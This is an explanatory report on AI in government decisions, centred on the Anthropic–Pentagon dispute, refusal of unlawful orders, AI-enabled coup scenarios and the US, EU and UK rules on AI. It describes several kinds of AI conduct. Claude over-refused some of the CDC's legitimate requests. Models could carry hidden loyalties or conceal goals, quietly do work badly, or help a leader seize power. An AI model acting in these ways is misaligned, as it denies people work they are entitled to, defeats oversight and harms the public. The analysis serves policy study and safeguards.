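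## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and officials' power to refuse orders

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its model, Claude. The company refused, and the government banned it from federal work. The dispute matters for public choices because governments depend on staff who can refuse unlawful orders, and it is unclear whether AI that takes over their work could or should refuse them.

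### The two excluded uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

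Anthropic's chief executive explained the limits publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not permanently rule out autonomous weapons, but he thought today's models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person.

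In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, made this demand general policy on 9 January, when its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every contract to supply AI.

### From a deadline to a government-wide ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also said the Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as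 essential.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. But the formal letter that followed excluded the company only from work on national security systems.

Two social media posts led civilian agencies across much of the government to block or suspend Claude within about a week. These agencies included the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, although the dispute had nothing to do with their work.

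Congress wrote the supply chain law out of concern that an adversary might sabotage military computer systems. Under secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic fitted this description. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for cyber defence.

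### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military purchasing law known as section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |

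In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

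The judges in Washington gave more weight to what Anthropic might do next. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The fear was that a model would fail to do work the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered, but it could train the next one differently. Lin, however, noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version before anyone uses it, and that the government did not explain in its record why such tests would miss a hidden bias.

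Anthropic's victory in court changed little at the Pentagon. After the California ruling, Michael said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

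### Whether a government or its supplier should set the limits

Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and can vote him out, but they have no vote on who runs Anthropic. Common Dreams quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying of operational decisions, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms." Michael also says that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them for permission to cross one of the limits. If drones are attacking a base and only an autonomous defence is fast enough, a commander can't wait for a company's permission.

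A vendor with different politics could use the same power. If an environmental agency depended on a model whose owner disliked pollution laws, the owner could block a policy that voters chose by forbidding the model's use in factory inspections. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such restrictions create when the military relies on a vendor.

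The Pentagon also considered the limits unnecessary. According to the magazine *Reason*, Michael said the department would never conduct unconstitutional surveillance because it is already illegal. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need* reports that another official said the department's own rules already prevent it from removing human judgement from the use of force. But those rules require only "appropriate levels" of judgement, and the department decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the rules.

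Anthropic replies that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. If buying location records is legal, "any lawful use" includes feeding millions of them to Claude. The government's own lawyers also decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and a court may never hear of it. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does. In most trades, a supplier can also decline a job. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor.

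The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. Still, a supplier's terms are a poor defence against surveillance, because Anthropic couldn't have detected a breach and the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI within hours of the ban. A law passed by Congress would apply whichever model the government bought.

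### Refusal as a check on rulers

Amodei gave another reason for the limit on weapons in an interview with the New York Times. He said the constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders" (quoted in Salon, 2026). Rulers need other people to carry out their decisions, and each of those people can refuse, delay or tell someone.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. An officer responsible for the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters, and commanders later testified that they had not followed orders to drag lawmakers out. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and it ended about six hours after it began. Crowds also blocked the soldiers, and some of the same commanders had sent troops in the first place.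 But the vote might not have happened if every order had taken effect immediately.

Civil servants can also slow down an order, but AI can make it easier to bypass them. For example, DOGE used ChatGPT's answers to overrule staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities.

An unlawful order is more likely to be stopped if it needs many people, because any of them might refuse. Suppose it needs 20 officials, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. With five officials, it rises to 59%. If copies of a single AI model do all 20 jobs and either all refuse or all obey, the same 10% chance of refusal leaves a 90% chance that the order is carried out. But one model that reliably refuses unlawful orders would be a stronger check than the 20 officials.

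### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

The best-known analysis of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. They describe three risk factors.

An army could replace soldiers with robots that obey the head of state. In one scenario, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but don't specify which takes priority. When the two conflict, some robots carry out illegal orders. Nobody in this scenario has hidden anything, and the president may have asked for obedience only because he wanted an efficient army.

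A model could pass every test while secretly serving one person. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced his engineers with obedient AI. He could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the military could eventually buy one. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

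A few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a takeover. They would need far fewer human helpers, so fewer people could reveal what they were doing.

All three need AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, when the analysis came out. Forethought means AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development and strategic planning. Both kinds of loyalty also require that institutions such as armies have already put that AI in important positions. Exclusive access could come first because it doesn't require this.

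AI has advanced quickly since then, and a mild form of exclusive access now exists. Anthropic used Mythos and briefed senior officials on it before anyone outside the company had access, and the government's early-access framework gives officials a similar head start on other models. A short lead in cyber defence is very far from a coup. No army could yet operate without human soldiers, so the danger from obedient robots is still a prediction.

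### Obstacles and objections

A leader who wants an obedient AI workforce has to buy it, test it and dismiss the people it replaces, and those people can object in the meantime. Forethought expects heavy scrutiny of military systems but fears that a tense rivalry with another country could rush that scrutiny. The leader also doesn't need to replace everybody, since replacing the officer who approves flights over the capital might be enough. Staff cuts can also remove people when no leader is planning an obedient AI workforce, as at the Department of Agriculture.

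**Rival institutions** would still constrain a president. Courts, legislatures, state governments and the press do not take orders from him, and Anthropic could challenge his ban within days. But these institutions rely on people to enforce their decisions. The Korean assembly's vote ended martial law because the soldiers left. If machines loyal to Yoon had surrounded the building, the vote would still have been valid but might have changed nothing. Rival institutions therefore protect the public best before a leader controls the means of force, while they can still block a purchase or deployment.

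AI could also make abuse easier to prove. An official can later deny giving an unlawful order aloud, but an order to a model can leave a record of its exact words, as DOGE's prompt did. Such records deter a leader only if he can't delete them and someone outside his control can read them.

Human refusal is an unreliable check. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years despite an early warning from government lawyers. Most officials obey most orders, partly because they can lose their careers by refusing. A model doesn't face that risk, so in principle a developer could make it refuse more readily than a typical official would.

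That raises the opposite danger, that models could overrule elected governments. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests malice, but a private company's safety settings had hindered work on dangerous diseases that was part of the agency's job. If a model refused to help repeal a regulation because it had been trained to see the regulation as good, it would take a decision away from voters.

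### AI that follows the law as well as its user

Some legal scholars want to keep the check without giving models political power. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to take illegal actions, even when a user orders them to. Forethought recommends similar rules, and also recommends that models refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty into another model.

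If a minister tells a benefits agency's AI to cut a payment by 5%, and the law lets her set the amount, the AI should do it, however harsh the cut seems. If she tells it to stop payments to everyone who signed a petition against her, it should refuse and say why. Its opinion of her politics should not affect either decision.

A model that accepts every lawful order and refuses unlawful ones would satisfy an "any lawful use" clause, so it is formally close to what the Pentagon asked for. But the Pentagon presumably wants to judge for itself what is lawful, and its commanders could see a model that makes its own judgement as another supplier with a veto.

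Judging legality can be very hard. Two federal courts studied much the same events for months and reached opposite results on Anthropic's designation, with one judge dissenting. A model might have only seconds to decide. Developers could restrict refusals to clearly illegal orders and have the model refer doubtful ones to a person outside the chain of command. That would cover the order about the petition but not the purchase of location records, which is legal.

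A model also depends on what its user tells it. An official could falsely claim that a court had approved a search, or split an illegal task into twenty harmless-looking pieces and give each to a separate copy. A ruler with a loyal legislature can also change the law first. Law-following AI would then enforce the new law more consistently than reluctant officials would, which is perhaps the most serious objection to such AI. No one has settled whether a government could order a version without the restriction, or who would check that the model it received was the one it had tested.

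### Open and silent refusal

A model could also refuse without saying so, by doing a task badly on purpose, and that causes different problems. Claude's refusals of the disease agency's requests were visible, so Anthropic could learn of them and help fix the problem.

If a model openly refuses a minister's order, she can ask for the reason, correct a misunderstanding, go to court or give the job to someone else. But if it quietly does the work badly, she may conclude that the policy has failed. The Korean officers who stalled were not open about it that night either, but they later explained themselves under oath and risked punishment. A model can't answer for its choice in that way, and the same model could do the same in many offices at once.

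Michael warned in his memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases". A tendency to hold back on certain tasks would be one example, but any vendor's model could have it, so excluding Anthropic alone would not remove the risk.

### Safeguards that the next government inherits

Any rule for when an AI may act can also be used as a guide to getting around it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to study what happens when one government builds such checks and a hostile one takes over.

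The model divides an executive's possible actions into the clearly permitted, the clearly forbidden and a contested set between them. Law alone doesn't settle the contested cases, so an agency that uses AI needs a procedure that marks each action "pass", which lets it go ahead, or "flag", which delays or blocks it. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the *alignment surface*.

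In the first of three stages, laws and long-term investments fix the basic safeguards. In the second, institutions under pressure to modernise decide how widely to use AI and how far to standardise its checks. In the third, a new executive takes over, who is autocratic with probability *δ* and otherwise democratic. An autocrat can break the rules openly or look for harmful actions that still pass the checks.

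A leader might want a regulator to harass his opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, he has to persuade many officers to bend the rules in the same direction, and any of them may leak. With an AI reviewer, an official can rewrite the justification until it passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, 50 attempts give a 92% chance that at least one passes. If the official took the same 50 drafts to human reviewers, and each attempt carried an independent 2% risk that someone would tell a journalist, the chance of a leak would be 64%.

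Peterson's main result is a dilemma about written rules. Clear standards and good records deter blatant abuse because violations stand out. But once blatant abuse is deterred, making the checks more uniform and easier to audit can increase the danger, because a bad-faith insider can more easily learn what passes. In the model, this kind of abuse becomes worthwhile past a certain threshold. A government that expands its use of AI during a crisis may cross that threshold, and later democratic governments may struggle to undo enough of the new procedures to get back below it.

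These results follow from the model's assumptions, and no data yet show how often a real government would behave this way. Officials also exploited paper procedures long before AI. Peterson does not want agencies to abandon standards or records, which also protect people from arbitrary treatment. More practically, an agency could limit how often an official may resubmit the same case and send the failed versions to a reviewer whom the executive can't dismiss.

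## What the cases share and which deployments need scrutiny first

A cancelled book grant and a reordered news feed are hard to compare, but six questions help. How many people does the output reach? Can one party change it for everyone? Would the people affected notice? Can they contest it? Could a person refuse to do the work, or a rival supplier replace the system? Can anyone undo the effect?

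| Case | Reach | Who can change it for everyone? | Would people notice? | Can they contest it? | Could someone refuse or replace it? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots advising officials | Everyone under the policy | The vendor | No | Only the final policy | Yes, officials can ask elsewhere | Usually |
| Rules drafted with AI | Everyone under the rule | The agency | The rule, but not a missing option | Yes, by comment and lawsuit | Staff can object | Slowly |
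| AI sorting of public responses | Everyone who responds | The agency | Hardly ever | Hardly | Officials can change the tags | Yes, until the decision |
| Humanities grants | Over 1,400 grants | Whoever writes the prompt | The loss, but not the prompt | Yes, in court | Staff objected and lost | The money, but not the lost time |
| Chatbots answering voters | About 8% of US adults | The vendor | Rarely | No | Yes, voters can look elsewhere | Not after the vote |
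| X's feed | X's users | X | Rarely | No | Users can switch feeds | Only partly |
| AI research for shareholder votes | Shareholders, staff and neighbours | The investment firm | No | Hardly | Staff can override it | Sometimes, at a later meeting |
| Military use of AI models | Potentially whole populations | The government, or the vendor in a new version | Not if it is secret | Rarely | A vendor can refuse, but a rival can step in | Often not |

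In every case, one party can change the output for everyone at once, and the people affected would rarely notice the AI's role. The cases differ most in whether people can contest the result. Someone who loses a grant gets a letter and can sue, but a voter who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot has no decision to appeal. Even where people have rights, those rights usually apply to the letter or the published rule, and the AI may have been used months earlier.

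The table makes refusal look more effective than it was in practice. A refusal protects the public only if the person in charge can't easily overrule or replace whoever refuses. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) objected, but DOGE overruled them within days. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

### Where the evidence of influence is strong

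The best evidence comes from the humanities grants and X's feed. DOGE's spreadsheet shows ChatGPT's answers beside the grants DOGE cancelled, although DOGE would probably have cancelled many of them anyway. On X, a randomised experiment measured a change in users' attitudes, but it tested the 2023 feed. Chatbots have given voters wrong information, and they have changed opinions in survey experiments, but nobody has shown that they changed an election result.

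In several other cases, influence is plausible but unproven. SweetREX had a clear slant towards deleting rules, and Consult's errors swapped the top two themes on one question, but no one has traced either to a changed policy. The same is true of chatbots that advise ministers and of JPMorgan's research tool. The danger from armies of obedient AI is still hypothetical.

This order partly reflects which data outsiders could get. A lawsuit exposed the NEH documents, and researchers could test X's feed without the company's help, but ministers' prompts mostly stay secret. A ministry's chatbot may therefore have influence even if the evidence for it is weak.

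### One pipeline rule in four steps

Errors may be more dangerous when institutions use AI at several stages of one decision. In the earlier invented example of a pipeline rule, the Department of Transportation proposes valve inspections every three years instead of every year. No known case combines all four steps, but institutions already use AI for each kind of task.

1. **AI writes comments.** An industry group uses a language model to write 6,000 letters about the cost of inspections, and real people agree to sign them. Another 2,000 people write their own. One of them, an engineer, warns that the valve's seal tends to fail after 18 months. Staff check that the senders are real, and they are.
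2. **AI sorts them.** The software tags the engineer's letter "supports inspections", along with 900 others. Staff check a random sample of 200 of the 8,000 comments, so there is a 2.5% chance that they look at hers. A reviewer who does see it may accept the tag, because she does support inspections.
3. **AI drafts the rule.** A model writes the preamble from the list of themes. It reports that most commenters worried about costs and that some preferred frequent inspections. A lawyer compares each sentence with the list and finds no mistakes.
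4. **A chatbot explains the rule.** A woman who lives near the pipeline asks whether three years is safe. The chatbot replies that the department considered the comments and found no specific evidence of extra risk. Staff had tested the chatbot against the published preamble, and its answer matches.

The lawyer and the chatbot's testers did their jobs properly, but they compared one AI output with another and never checked the original comments. Suppose a reviewer who reads the comments has a 50% chance of catching an error. If three reviewers read them independently, the error survives 12.5% of the time. If only one reads them and the other two check against the summary, it survives 50% of the time.

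A deliberate tilt could get through in the same way. An official could merge "seal failures" into "general safety concerns", ask the drafting model to explain why three years is enough, and tell the chatbot to answer only from the published rule. That last instruction is a sensible way to stop a chatbot from inventing things, but here it would also stop it from mentioning the seal.

The engineer could still help someone sue, but only if she reads the long final rule months later and notices that it ignores her point. Skerry argues in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, that people would have to verify everything the AI relied on and look for what it missed. She thinks this would probably take longer than having experts assemble the evidence themselves.

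She may be right about the complete check. At three minutes a comment, reading all 8,000 would take 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person. It would be faster to read every comment that makes a technical claim and email all commenters the tags their comments received. The engineer is most likely to notice that the tag "supports inspections" misses her point.

### The US test for high-impact AI

The "high-impact" label in the US inventory comes from an April 2025 memo by OMB, the White House budget office. To qualify, a use must meet the "principal basis" test and have a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to government services. The memo also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI output is a principal basis for the decision. These include decisions on benefits, hiring, medical care and policing.

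Drafting rules, sorting public comments and advising officials are not on the list. An agency could still decide that the pipeline rule qualifies because it affects safety. To do so, it would have to accept that the AI's draft was a principal basis for the rule, which officials could easily deny.

Another part of the memo describes risk much more broadly, including AI that "merely informs" a decision, even if the people involved don't know how much it influenced them. The engineer's letter fits this description closely, but the compulsory safeguards apply only to high-impact uses.

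The memo also exempts small, short pilots and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations. It does not cover AI in national security systems (AGORA, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025). It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an American version of Australia's Robodebt calculation would not count as AI.

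The humanities grants would arguably qualify, because ChatGPT's answers helped decide who kept public money. But the memo came out the same month as the cancellations, and agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place. A prompt that two people run once is also easy to leave out of an inventory.

### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. One list of these systems covers areas such as hiring, education, essential services and policing, and includes AI intended to influence elections or how people vote.

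The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that an election system counts as high-risk only if its purpose is to influence votes and people are directly exposed to its output. A campaign's persuasive chatbot qualifies, whether or not it persuades anyone, and so does an AI tool that matches voters with parties. Software that drafts slogans for party staff to review doesn't qualify, because the public isn't directly exposed to its output.

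The category also excludes general recommendation systems, even though the Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions. X's feed would therefore probably be excluded, despite its measured effect on attitudes. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, separately requires large platforms to manage risks and be open about their systems.

General chatbots are harder to classify. The Commission's draft guidelines would exclude a chatbot with sufficient safeguards, such as clearly declining to give voting advice. In the BBC's test in Wales, some chatbots refused and then recommended a party anyway. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reads the draft as covering a general chatbot that lacks such a safeguard, but finds it unclear how far this coverage extends. The final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, could settle the point by requiring a chatbot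 to keep refusing when the user rephrases the question.

A test of intention usefully limits the law's reach. A law that covered everything that might affect a vote could apply to search engines and newspaper websites, whose owners would then have to measure political effects that researchers struggle to detect. But a test of intention is badly suited to catching accidental bias, and the bias that the Dutch regulator found in voting advice may have been accidental.

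EU law is better than the US test in one respect. A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human makes the final decision, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission explains why in its discussion of AI lie detectors at borders, where officers may rely too much on the system even if the final decision is theirs. A minister could also rely too much on a chatbot's briefing, but the list does not include policy advice.

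None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before most of the AI Act started to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and only one standard had been published by October 2026.

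### Britain's transparency records

The records that British departments publish about their AI tools can be informative. Those for Redbox and Consult name the models and describe how officials were supposed to check the output. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* later put the number at 125.

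A transparency record describes a tool but not what officials do with it. Anyone can read how Redbox worked, but no record shows which policy papers it helped to write. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold details that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people manipulate the system. The wider public sector is encouraged but not required to publish records.

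Compulsory publication doesn't guarantee useful information. Australia has required most of its federal agencies to publish statements about their AI use since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

The next table applies the three tests to the main kinds of use, as if each had happened in the US, the EU and Britain.

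| Use | US high-impact test | EU high-risk list | British record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes, in central government |
| Cancelling humanities grants | Arguably | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Drafting rules | Not presumed | No | Perhaps the tool, but not the draft |
| Sorting public responses | Not presumed | No | Yes |
| Advising a minister | Unlikely | No | Perhaps the tool, but not the advice |
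| General chatbot asked how to vote | No | Only without sufficient safeguards | No |
| Social media feed | No | No | No |
| Research for shareholder votes | No | No | No |

The tests work best for software with one fixed job, such as assessing benefit claims. They work less well for a general tool like ChatGPT, which has answered a British minister's questions, written reasons for cancelling grants and suggested candidates to voters. If a government registers it once as a general assistant, the register won't show whether an official uses it to correct his spelling or to reject 700 projects.

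### Disclosing AI use in rulemaking

Agencies could disclose how they used AI in making a particular rule, and US law may already require some of this. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, points out that agencies must reveal the critical facts behind a proposal. His organisation asked the Office of Personnel Management eleven questions about a proposed rule on the employment status of some career officials. The questions covered the AI product, the prompts, the outputs, and how staff used and checked those outputs. Ascher accepts that the disclosure requirements might not cover every use of AI.

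In the pipeline example, answers to these questions would show that the drafting model received only a list of themes. A safety group could then review the original comments before the rule took effect, but only if the department disclosed its method in time.

The main objection to publishing chatbot transcripts with every rule is that rulemaking already involves too much paperwork. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the US government took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to change one number, a limit on fine particles in the air. If transcripts added thousands of pages to each rule, few people would read them.

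Caputo therefore proposes a dossier for each AI system that records its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. An agency could reuse much of it across many decisions. He also wants a rule for when a model change matters enough to require a new public procedure. For example, an agency could run the old and new models on the same 1,000 past cases. If they disagreed on three, the agency could just note the change, but if they disagreed on 60, it should explain why they did.

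A dossier would not have revealed the problem with the NEH prompt, because ChatGPT itself had not changed. Agencies would also have to publish their standing instructions, which are usually short.

### Keeping logs as public records

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that US agencies log their AI use comprehensively and that the law treat the logs as federal records. Software could then search the logs for suspicious activity and alert an oversight body. Government contracts now often require AI companies to keep no data, so the companies can't supply evidence later.

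Logs would have preserved the Redbox conversations and would cover the informal AI use that US archive guidance lets officials leave unrecorded. But officials who expect their questions to become public may switch to chatbots on their own phones. Large collections of sensitive prompts would also attract hackers, and a government could search them for disloyal staff.

A compromise would be to publish standing instructions immediately and seal individual conversations for some years, though courts and auditors could see the conversations earlier. Someone other than the officials involved would have to hold the records.

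### Outside audits

The US memo already requires an independent review of each high-impact system's assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency. An outside auditor would have less reason to please the agency's leaders. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's weights to run a useful test. The memo suggests that agencies without such access can send the system questions and study its answers.

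Auditors need large samples to find rare errors. If a sorting tool drops an important point in 1% of comments, an auditor has to check about 300 comments to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. She also has to read the original comments, for the same reason as the reviewers in the pipeline example.

Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. This would give agencies a strong reason to pay for audits, but also a reason to choose easy ones. An audit can measure how accurately a model follows its instructions without testing whether the instructions are fair. For example, a better model than Fox's might have applied his idea of DEI perfectly without making that idea any fairer. Judges should therefore keep examining the instructions, however good the audit is.

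Forethought hopes AI can help with the auditing, because AI systems leave records that other AI systems can check. That would make large audits affordable, but people should still read at least a random part of the sample, in case the auditing system has the same blind spots as the system it checks.

### Using several suppliers

The US memo advises agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to prefer products that work with others. An agency with two vendors can drop one whose update introduces a slant. Keeping two vendors means the government has to pay for extra contracts, security checks and training.

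Having several suppliers to choose from mainly protects the government from a vendor. It doesn't protect the public from the government, and can even weaken that protection, because an agency that one company refuses can ask another. Legal limits that apply to every model therefore matter more than competition when it comes to surveillance and the use of force. Law-following AI might also help, if developers can make it work.

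### A real right of appeal

The US memo promises people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". A useful appeal needs a specific reason for the decision and time to reply, which the grant recipients did not get. It also needs a reviewer who judges the case before seeing the AI's answer and has the power to reverse the decision.

Reviewing appeals takes less work than it might seem. If a third of the 1,400 grant recipients had appealed and each review had required three hours, the reviews would have taken one person about 1,400 hours, or eight months. A benefits agency with hundreds of thousands of cases would need many more staff, but if it can't provide them, it has a good reason to automate fewer decisions.

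Appeals can't help people who never learn that AI affected them. Oversight of feeds, chatbots and comment sorting therefore has to rely mainly on audits.

### An order of priority

The order below gives most weight to documented harm, then to effects that nobody could undo, and then to reach.

1. AI that screens people for grants, benefits or jobs should come first. The harm is documented, one instruction can affect thousands of people, and simple tests would catch many mistakes. Dedyaev found that the US federal government most often uses AI for control, such as enforcement and surveillance, while cities use it more for services. Federal systems are therefore a sensible place to start.
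2. Military and domestic surveillance uses come second. There is much less evidence of harm to the public's choices, but people can't contest a secret system, and no court can reverse a death. Scrutiny has to happen before the government deploys the system.
3. Rule drafting and comment sorting are third. They can affect everyone, and the official tests largely miss them. The public can still comment and sue, which is why they rank below surveillance.
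4. Social media feeds are fourth. X's feed had a measurable effect, but users can leave, and a government that supervises feeds closely could start to steer them itself. Regular experiments by independent researchers would be a better first step than rules about content.
5. Chatbots that answer voters are fifth for most of the year. Before an election, wrong deadlines and polling places should move near the top, because voters can't recover a missed vote. Hidden persuasion is less urgent, since the eight-week field experiment found so little of it.
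6. Chatbots that advise officials are sixth. Their influence could be large, but there is little direct evidence of it. A short record of how an official used the chatbot is cheap enough to introduce now.
7. AI research for shareholder votes is last, because most votes are not close and staff can override the tool.

Someone who cared mainly about reach would put feeds and chatbots at the top. New evidence could also change the order. If logs from a ministry showed that officials often adopted a chatbot's recommendation without considering others, policy advice should move up to third. Voter chatbots should rise if far more than 8% of adults start using them for election information, or if someone finds a vendor's hidden instruction to favour a candidate. If researchers repeated the X experiment on the current feed and found no effect, feeds could drop below voter chatbots. If agencies published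 their drafting prompts and outside auditors found that few options or comments were missing, rulemaking would need less attention.
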